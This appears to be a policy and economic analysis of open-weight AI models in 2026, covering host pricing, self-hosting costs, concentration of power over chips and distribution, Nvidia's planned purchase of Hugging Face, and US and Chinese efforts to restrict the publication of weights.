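Customers who buy an open model through a host also can't be fully sure of its quality. Hosts can set up the same weights differently, and some choices, such as storing the numbers less precisely to save memory, can make the answers worse. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis started an index in August 2026 to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. Customers of a closed laboratory have fewer versions to check.

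Closed laboratories also sell through channels that large companies already use. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where a customer may already have a contract and an approved security review. Such customers may also want technical support and a supplier that will accept some legal liability, and a company that hosts an open model itself may have neither.

Some buyers won't use a Chinese model. An American host can keep their data away from Moonshot, but they may still worry about behaviour the developer trained into the model, or about the US government restricting it later. The alternatives are much weaker. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, the best open model from outside China was Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which scored 31. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14. A bank that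 avoids Chinese models would have to give up 15 points to use an open model, so Anthropic and OpenAI face much less open competition for its business than the headline gap suggests.

### Did open releases lower closed models' prices?

The most expensive closed models did not get cheaper for much of 2026, even as open models caught up, which suggests that open models were not forcing closed laboratories to compete on price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8, as The Decoder pointed out. Anthropic released Opus 5 a week after K3's launch. It cost $2.03 per task, according to Artificial Analysis, less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 4.8.

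In September Anthropic kept the same list prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier request and doesn't need to process again, by 75%. Artificial Analysis found that the average task still cost 20% more than with Fable 5, so customers could pay more despite the price cut.

Anthropic cut its top list rates by 20% in November, to $8 and $40, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cut came days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and Moonshot was charging a quarter as much. This is the best candidate in this period for a price effect from open models, but the timing could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic gave no reason for the cut, and it was also competing with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a closed model that beat Fable 5.2 on one of the business benchmarks Anthropic published.

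Closed laboratories may also have pushed down the price of open models. Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3, bringing the price to exactly what OpenAI already charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. Regardless of its licence terms, Moonshot could hardly have charged more than a closed competitor whose model had similar abilities.

Prices would probably have fallen even without open models. Better algorithms and chips make a given level of ability cheaper every year, and Amodei thought in early 2025 that the cost of training a model to that level fell about fourfold annually. The prices of a few Claude models aren't enough to separate the effect of an open release from this trend. A researcher could do that by comparing how prices changed after the release for closed models that faced the new open rival and for closed models that didn't.

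Open models let customers refuse to pay high prices for work those models can do. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives the median price of a large open model as $0.53 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Anthropic can charge 15 to 19 times as much for Fable 5.2 only when the customer's task is too hard for those models. It also sells cheaper models for easier work, which compete directly with open models.

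### When self-hosting pays

A hypothetical software company uses 10 billion tokens a month, of which 70% are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. Artificial Analysis uses the same mix for its average prices. K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as K3, so its weights should take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a server with eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. The example assumes that each chip rents for $5 an hour on a monthly contract and that staff time to run the server costs $15,000 a month.

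| Option | Calculation | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 through the API | 7 billion tokens at $0.20 per million, 2 billion at $8 and 1 billion at $40 | $57,400 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro through a paid service | 10 billion at an average of $1.54 per million | $15,400 |
| GLM-5.3 through a paid service | 10 billion at an average of $0.90 per million | $9,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on one rented server | 8 chips at $5 an hour for 730 hours, plus $15,000 for staff | $44,200 |

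The company would save $42,000 a month by moving from Fable 5.2 to a hosted K3.1 Pro, provided K3.1 Pro was good enough and used about as many tokens for the same work. It could save about as much by choosing GPT-6.1 Sol, so it does not need an open model to cut its bill. Running its own server would also cost less than Fable 5.2, but almost three times as much as paying a host.

At these prices, one server would be cheaper than Fable 5.2 above 7.7 billion tokens a month, and cheaper than hosted K3.1 Pro above about 29 billion. The second threshold matters only if one server can handle that many tokens. Suppose it can generate 2,000 tokens per second, enough for about 60 simultaneous requests at the speed of Moonshot's own K3 service. Running day and night, it could process about 53 billion tokens a month in this mix, at a total cost of $0.84 per million. Self-hosting would then cost a little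 more than half as much as hosted K3.1 Pro.

Most companies don't have that much work at night. If the server were busy only eight hours a day, 22 working days a month, it could process about 12.7 billion tokens in that time. A host would charge about $19,500 to process them, but the server alone would cost $29,200 to rent for the month. Adding more servers wouldn't help, because each would cost more than it saved. Renting by the hour would help if the company could count on getting a server every morning. A host avoids the problem by filling its machines with requests from customers in different time zones.

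These results depend on the assumed rent and speed, which a company would need to test with its own software. Smaller open models are much easier to run, but hosts charge so little for them that a company would save little by running them itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averages $0.18 per million tokens, so 10 billion tokens a month would cost $1,800, about half the rent of a single chip in this example, and a company that self-hosts at that volume is mainly paying for privacy and control.

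### New competitors that build on open weights

Open weights make it cheaper to enter the market because a newcomer can start with a working model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its own coding model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A start-up that also had to pay for the original training might never have tried. Cursor still sells access to Claude, but it now has its own model to offer if Anthropic raises prices or cuts off its access, as it did to Windsurf.

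Hosting has attracted even more companies, none of which had to train the models they host. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers of K3 and 19 of K3.1 Pro, including the data company Databricks.

These businesses rely on someone else to train the next base model. Cursor can keep improving its copy of K2.5, but it would fall behind if Moonshot and the other open developers stopped publishing. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had only just passed $100 million in March 2026, about 1% of Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter alone. Moonshot still got close to the frontier, which suggests that new companies can enter the market even at that level. But it needs investors to keep going, and according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites, it has told them it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. Shareholders may want it to charge more for its models or stop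 giving away the best ones.

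## Does publishing weights spread control or move it?

Cursor got its coding model without paying for the original training, but it still depended on Moonshot's weights and access to chips. Critics of open AI often start from this kind of dependence. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't give away the data centres that run it, the website that distributes it or the next model. If a few companies keep those, open release may only change which companies have power.

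### The argument about chips

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems, but that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power, because AI also depends on data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. Lee, Li and Widder restate the central point in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), arguing that even a fully open model doesn't let the public participate meaningfully while a few firms control the computing needed to train and run it.

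Some supporters of openness accept much of this. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that the full cost of training a new frontier model is in the billions of dollars and that universities can hardly get computing power on that scale. He co-founded Databricks, which sells access to open models.

Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in an X post on 15 August 2026. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and attributed this to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power on them. He wrote that open weights "do help some" but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they shift power towards "those with the most compute and chips". He thought these were roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers.

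He didn't spell out every step, but his reasoning seems to be that a company with more chips can both train a better model and run more copies of it. If two firms download the same weights to write software, and one has a single server while the other has a thousand, both have the same right to use the model, but the second can get up to a thousand times as much work from it. If models keep getting more useful, that difference will matter more, and free weights might make chips more valuable.

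People who agree on this can still want different remedies. Amodei favours rules that constrain the frontier companies, including his own. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem "stuffy and elitist" but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Lee and colleagues want lasting public funding for the software that runs open models.

The replies mostly dealt with regulation. *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* (Vallejo, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker dropped his claim about Anthropic becoming the only private company, but argued that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few companies and chosen politicians. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says Baker thought the debate was over because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed the July letter supporting open weights. The signatures don't rebut Amodei's point, since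 several signatories sell the chips he was talking about.

David Sacks thought frontier AI was too powerful to leave in a few hands. A year earlier he had seen less danger of that, and in a post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he counted five major American companies competing at the frontier. Competition between them limits what any one can do, but five is a small number, and a start-up without billions of dollars can't easily join them.

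Replying to Amodei, Yann LeCun compared AI to the printing press and argued that societies need AI systems with varied values for the same reason they need a varied press. Amodei left out the related point that a country can adapt an open model to its own languages and politics with fairly modest hardware, even if American companies own most of the world's chips.

In the UN keynote that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun said that anyone starting an internet service in the late 1990s had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. He said commodity hardware and open-source software had replaced those products within a few years, and he expects the same to happen in AI. But open-source software succeeded on cheap machines, and LeCun acknowledged that large language models need enormous amounts of computing power and memory. The history of the internet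 also gives Amodei some support. Amazon, Microsoft and Google built vast cloud businesses on open-source software, so free code spread while control of data centres became more concentrated.

### What it takes to run a very large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, need the weights in fast memory. A large accelerator commonly has 192 gigabytes of it, so the model needs at least eight of them.

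Even eight chips, with 1,536 gigabytes between them, could not hold the file Moonshot published, which is 1.56 terabytes. The calculated size is smaller and would fit, but it would leave 136 gigabytes for everything else, including the working data for each conversation in progress. The server in the earlier self-hosting example, with eight 288-gigabyte chips, would hold the published file and leave about 740 gigabytes free.

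Renting that server would cost about $350,000 a year. Buying older chips instead would cost roughly $565,000, before paying for the rest of the machines, electricity or staff. That estimate is based on Anthropic's March 2025 submission, which valued almost 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s at $40 million, or about $23,500 each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's weights takes 20 of them. Servers usually hold eight, so the owner would probably buy 24.

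A large hospital or a university could find that money if it had a good reason to, but most small charities and households couldn't.

Serving the public costs far more than running a private copy. If one server can handle about 60 requests at a time, as assumed in the earlier example, a national service with 100,000 people waiting for answers at once would need about 1,700 servers, with more than 13,000 chips in total. Renting them would cost about $49 million a month. Many organisations can afford to run K3 for themselves, but far fewer could afford to offer it to a whole country.

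Partly because of the temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 in June, the UK was assessing the damage it would suffer if it lost access to frontier models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn. Its plans to reduce that risk include £1.1 billion for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for sovereign AI. An open model's weights would protect the UK from another withdrawal only if it also had enough chips to run them.

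### Smaller models and the software that runs them

Smaller models need much less hardware. The table uses the same 4 bits per parameter and counts only the weights.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | An ordinary computer |
| 27 billion | 13.5 gigabytes | A good laptop or a high-end gaming card |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte accelerator |
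| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | Eight 192-gigabyte accelerators |

In November 2026 Willison ran the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 on his laptop. A computer running a model that size usually has to read all the weights from memory for each token it produces, so memory speed matters more than processor speed. If a laptop reads 270 gigabytes per second and the weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, it can produce at most roughly 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person but not for a busy office.

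Amodei's argument is much weaker for anyone who needs only a small model, because millions of people already own hardware that can run one. But developers may restrict small models less than large ones, as Alibaba did when it restricted only the larger version of Qwen 3.8. Small models also do worse on hard tasks, although that gap may matter less as developers distil more of large models' abilities into small ones.

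People also need software to run these models, and much of it, including the popular tools Ollama and LM Studio, relies on llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov started this free program in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama models on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted over three years. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team did more. The code for Nvidia's chips received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face.

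Lee and colleagues conclude that control over local AI is passing to chip makers, model distributors and a few maintainers. Their figures show who does the work, and doing that work gives those companies influence over what runs well and on which machines. The figures are weaker evidence that any company has used this influence against users. By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 types of hardware, including chips from AMD, Apple, Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm, none of which has a large share of the cloud market for AI chips. Anyone unhappy with the maintainers can also copy the code and develop their own version, although keeping up with new models and chips would take a lot of skilled work.

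Hardware prices are a more immediate problem. According to Lee and colleagues, a graphics card that could run the original Llama model cost at least $1,599 in 2023, and the same kind of card now costs about $3,399.

### Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. If the deal goes through, the core team behind llama.cpp will work for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres.

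Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Investors had valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023. Nvidia's largest previous acquisition was Mellanox, for $6.9 billion.

Hugging Face's current revenue can hardly justify that price, so Nvidia presumably cares more about the company's position. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and over 200,000 companies use it to find, test and deploy AI. Many of them will later need chips.

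Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and that developers could keep choosing their own models, software frameworks, clouds, hosts and chips. He said the site would not require Nvidia hardware and would continue to support rival accelerators. He also wrote that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached him about a sale.

Nvidia could keep all of these promises and still gain an advantage. It might make its own chips the default, support a competitor's new chip a few months late, or study which models companies are testing before they order hardware. It also publishes more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face, and would be running the site where they compete with everyone else's. Nvidia could also change a promise made in a blog post much more easily than a condition imposed by a court or regulator.

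The US Justice Department has been looking at similar concerns. Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the questions run alongside a years-long investigation into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured chip buyers. Nvidia was also in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, a developer of open models. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* adds that Hugging Face hosts models and also sells AI infrastructure.

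An inquiry doesn't mean officials have found a violation. In late October the department declined to comment, and Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

If Nvidia did favour its own products, developers could use other sites. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Ollama, Docker Hub, GitLab, Kaggle, ModelScope and GitHub as places to download models, in addition to the developers' own websites. Companies own all six, but a copy of the weights works equally well wherever it comes from, and a permissive licence lets anyone post another. Leaving Hugging Face would still be inconvenient, since many tools download from it by default. Nvidia could make things harder for a rival, but it couldn't take a model away from people who already had it, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access to Claude.

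### Meta's change of course

A download site can only distribute models that developers choose to publish. Meta had published Llama models since February 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg explained why in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's for its phone apps. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

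In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights. That same month, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) described Meta's commitment to open release as "undiminished under competitive pressure".

Companies that had built products on Llama 4 could no longer expect to download a better version for free. They had to keep using an ageing model, pay Meta for access to the new one, or adapt their products to another developer's weights. MacCarthy reported that Meta later planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so its change of course may be temporary. Still, Meta decides whether to release the weights of each new model, and its users have no say in the decision.

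### Who pays for open models?

Developers have to recover the cost of open models from something else, and the ways they do so suggest when they might stop publishing.

Chip makers and cloud companies gain when models are cheap because customers can spend more on computing. A company with $100,000 for an AI project could spend all of it on computing if the model were free, but only $60,000 if the model cost $40,000. Lee and colleagues cite research on earlier open-source software that found the same motive, with firms helping to make one product free because they sold something people used with it. This gives Nvidia a lasting reason to support open models, but not ones that run equally well on competitors' chips.

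Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to the models they publish. Free weights attract developers and publicity, and some of those developers become paying customers. Moonshot also uses its K3 licence to seek a share of what large hosts earn. Publishing weights this way works as long as hosts don't take too many of the publisher's customers. A company near the frontier may eventually decide it would earn more by keeping its best model closed.

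OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but kept its strongest models for paying customers. A laboratory can do this indefinitely, and as long as it does, its open models will be weaker than its best closed ones.

Governments and charities can pay for models that don't need to make a profit, such as Switzerland's Apertus, but few have budgets close to those of the frontier laboratories. LeCun hopes to solve this through Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one model together. Each partner would train on its own data and machines and exchange only the model's parameters. No single company could then withhold the next version's weights. LeCun said he had tried to get Meta's leadership to play a large part, without success.

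Tapestry would spread ownership of training but would not reduce the computing required, and its partners would have to agree on what to build. It held its first workshop in May 2026, so it is too early to count on it to replace commercial developers.

For now, users who want the best open model depend heavily on Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro was well ahead of every other open model in November. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, or the Chinese government stopped it from publishing, users could keep K3.1 Pro, but they might wait months for another developer to match it.

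### Which levers spread and which move

An organisation that can run its own copy of a model gains the most control. According to Noqta (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos argued in June 2026 that, besides having the privacy and stability of self-hosting, users can audit the model's full reasoning and can't lose access through a political order. These advantages last even if Nvidia dominates the chip market, at least until the organisation needs new chips.

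More organizations can modify an open-weight model than can train one from scratch, because fine-tuning costs much less. For instance, the legal technology start-up Harvey built Tenet by training K3 on legal data, and David Sacks cited Tenet in Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) as an example of American innovation.

However, most users of large open models will rent access from a host. The table shows what happens to each lever when a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence.

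| Lever | What happens to it on release | What limits whoever has it |
|---|---|---|
| Modification and resale | Spreads widely | Skill and the cost of fine-tuning |
| Version and withdrawal | Spreads to anyone who keeps a copy | The need for hardware or a willing host |
| Observation and refusal | Spreads to self-hosters; passes to hosts for everyone else | Customers can change hosts |
| Price of access | Passes mostly to hosts | Competition from other hosts |
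| Supply of chips | Stays with chip makers, mainly Nvidia | Rival chips and smaller models |
| Main download site | Stays with Hugging Face, and may pass to Nvidia | Other sites and existing copies |
| Next release | Stays with the developer | Other open developers |

Competition among hosts limits some of these powers better than others. With 19 providers offering K3.1 Pro, no single host can do much harm by refusing a customer, or charge far above its costs without losing business. Customers can also choose which host sees their queries, but switching hosts doesn't make those queries private.

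Hosts also cannot protect customers from a rise in the cost of chips. In the earlier example, a fully used K3.1 Pro server cost $0.84 per million tokens, about $0.56 for chip rent and the rest for staff. If chip rents rose by half and staff costs stayed the same, the total would rise to about $1.12. Every host renting those chips would face the same rise in rent.

Amodei is therefore largely right about who can do the most with AI. His argument is weaker about who controls a particular user, because a chip maker that sells a hospital its server doesn't see the hospital's queries or choose which model it runs. Open release also benefits companies other than the frontier laboratories, including hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which have much less power over their customers than the only seller of a closed model does.

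## Can governments restrict open weights?

A government can stop a developer in its own country from publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are out, it can't recall them, but it can still pressure the companies that host the model and the businesses that use it, and limit the supply of chips it runs on. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had banned open weights. American officials had considered several ways to discourage businesses from using Chinese models, and China had proposed export licences for some of its developers' releases.

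| Where a government acts | Law or proposal | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | China's draft export catalogue; US export orders on closed models | Developers at home | Developers abroad |
| Publication | US export rules, which generally leave out published material | Almost nobody | Every public copy |
| Hosting | A US plan, never adopted, to make hosts liable for Chinese models | Hosts in the United States | Hosts abroad and private copies |
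| Business use | Limits on government purchasing; a US proposal to require disclosure | Public bodies, contractors and companies | Individuals, and companies that hide their use |
| Chips | US export controls | Chinese developers and hosts | Chips already in use, smuggled chips and small models |

### Export law and published files

Export law usually requires a seller to get a licence before sending something to a foreign customer. This works for closed weights, because a company that transfers them knows who will receive them. Published weights have no particular recipient, and US export rules generally don't cover software or technical information that is already public.

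The Biden administration kept this exception when it tried to control weights in January 2025. Its rule covered certain closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded any model whose weights were public. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them online. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule that May.

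The exception looks odd, but removing it would have drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

Officials have much more power over a closed model. The June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

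With an open model, a government has to act earlier, before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing advanced models in tiers before publishing them in full. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. The Chinese government could have examined the model in use during that time and stopped the release, but the US government had no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing it.

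### Are weights protected speech?

A US law that required a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that let officials block publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but the law on weights is unsettled.

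Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. That can't be the whole test, since nobody can read the numbers in a video file either, and the First Amendment still protects the film. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that there is a strong case for treating language models as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If they are pure speech, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and restrict no more than necessary.

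A film contains what its makers chose to put in it. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot may express an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer would reject, so its answers are hard to describe as one person communicating with another. The article still allows that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

Lawmakers may not need to wait for an answer on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably doesn't, but they describe a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, so an agency could face a constitutional challenge even if they are right. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In other licensing cases, the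 Supreme Court has required short deadlines and quick review by a judge.

American users could also challenge a ban on Chinese models. Moonshot would have a weak claim to American constitutional rights, but these users would have a stronger one. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people write to the Post Office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful and observes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing. Such restrictions limit what the government buys without stopping anyone else from publishing or reading anything.

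### American proposals against Chinese models

Those purchasing rules cover Pentagon systems, federal contracts and state-owned devices. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Officials had also considered limits on private companies. On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot introduced K3, Axios reported that they were considering such limits again. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026) both summarise the report. According to Axios's sources, in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. It had also circulated a draft rule against Chinese open models under its supply-chain security powers. The National Security Agency and the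 national cyber director's office had discussed public warnings. The White House had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies could keep the models secure and accepted liability for failures.

None of these plans took effect. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026) reports that officials who worried about harming innovation had stopped the draft rule. By July 2026 some of them, including the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in K3.

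On paper, the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, so it may not cover someone who downloads a public file from one. Axios's sources nevertheless expected a listing to cut American companies off from a laboratory's technology unless they had a licence. A listing could deter companies even if it didn't cover downloads. Financial sanctions on Moonshot would be a bigger obstacle for large American hosts, because the K3 licence requires them to have an agreement with Moonshot. A permissive licence makes a model harder to restrict through its developer. GLM-5, for example, has an MIT licence, so companies can host it without an agreement with Z.AI.

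The liability order would have affected more people, since most users of large models depend on a host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government drop export controls that don't work and pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because a host can see its customers' queries. But no host can prove by inspecting the weights that a Chinese model has no hidden behaviour. If the order had required that proof, it would have worked much like a ban.

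One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months a leading AI laboratory or its allies propose banning open models. The source didn't name a laboratory, and Amodei wrote a week later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. The claim is a reason to want records of the private meetings, but is weak evidence by itself against any company.

### From a possible ban to disclosure

The administration also wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. In June it was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, even though a multi-agency panel had already approved the additions, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. By mid-October no open-weight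 developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic, meanwhile, had changed its service so that users could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

In November, Reuters reported that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

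Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would be among the companies affected. It told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate. A simple label wouldn't distinguish Airbnb from a company that sends customers' messages to Alibaba's own API, which gives Alibaba far more access. The label would be more useful if it also showed who runs the model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, thinks some risk remains even when American companies use their own machines. That is possible, because hosting a model locally doesn't remove what its developer trained into it.

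Moolenaar and another committee chairman have also written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Any broad restriction would now disrupt a lot of existing work. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

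### Chip controls may encourage open release

Chip controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train new models and for Chinese hosts to serve many customers, but they don't affect copies of models that people already have. Reuters credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China, sometimes without punishment.

Chip controls may give Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that these companies have too few chips to meet users' demand while also training their next models. If a company publishes a model, American hosts can run it on chips that the company can't easily buy. The company also gains attention from investors and possible recruits. Chip shortages are only one reason for open release, but they could make chip controls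 less effective at reducing the spread of Chinese open models.

### Beijing's support for openness and control

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot introduced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was the need for security and controllability. For that reason, Webster disagrees with people who took Xi's call for openness as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risks. He sees a tension between openness and security that the government hasn't resolved.

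*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that nine days before the speech, Reuters reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. The options went as far as forbidding public release.

Webster is certain that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In return, China gained prestige and possible customers for its cloud companies, and put pressure on American laboratories' prices.

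Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to change this. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) presents open models as vital to activists opposing authoritarian governments. Webster thinks the Chinese state can manage that threat, because people there must verify their identities to get online and reach a large audience, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. An open model could still help a dissident translate documents or study privately. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to prompt a crackdown, although American and British government testers had found that recent Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive hacking.

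### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need permission to export. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* translates the version then in force, whose latest additions were technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, and 23 of these 40 concern AI.

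*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, says the technologies prohibited from export include core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data and from agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) says the draft also targets the highest-ranked general models. If a model's rank decides whether it needs a licence, its developer may not know whether one is required until shortly before release.

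AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, says the draft covers models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and other online software. The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters of other open-source technology would get simpler licensing but might still need a licence.

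Under these rules, Moonshot could keep selling access to K3 abroad, and everyone could keep the published weights. If its next model contained a restricted technology, Moonshot could also sell access to it, but would apparently need permission before publishing the weights. The government could therefore block the release of new weights without acting against existing copies.

The effect would depend on how officials use the licences. The ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export, and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as software that writes and modifies malware by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country. Little would change if officials quickly approved nearly every model, but they could make the process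 slower or stricter without another public announcement. They would also need good tests. CNAS warns that a dangerous model could pass a badly designed test and then spread around the world.

Open releases continued at first, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within three weeks of the draft. But companies had to register certain technology transfers from the day the draft appeared. The consultation closed on 15 November, but there was no news of a final version by early December, so developers still didn't know which future models would need a licence.

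### Which do governments prefer, an interface or a file?

China's draft is the best evidence that a government prefers its companies to export access to models rather than the weights themselves. If a Chinese company provides a model through an API, the company can see how foreigners use it, and Beijing can order the company to cut off their access. Neither is possible once the company publishes the weights.

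But the draft doesn't prove that Beijing wants to monitor foreign users. Export controls are meant to keep technology at home, and an API customer gets answers without getting the technology that produces them. APIs also earn money for Chinese companies. Those reasons could explain the exemption even if no official cared about surveillance.

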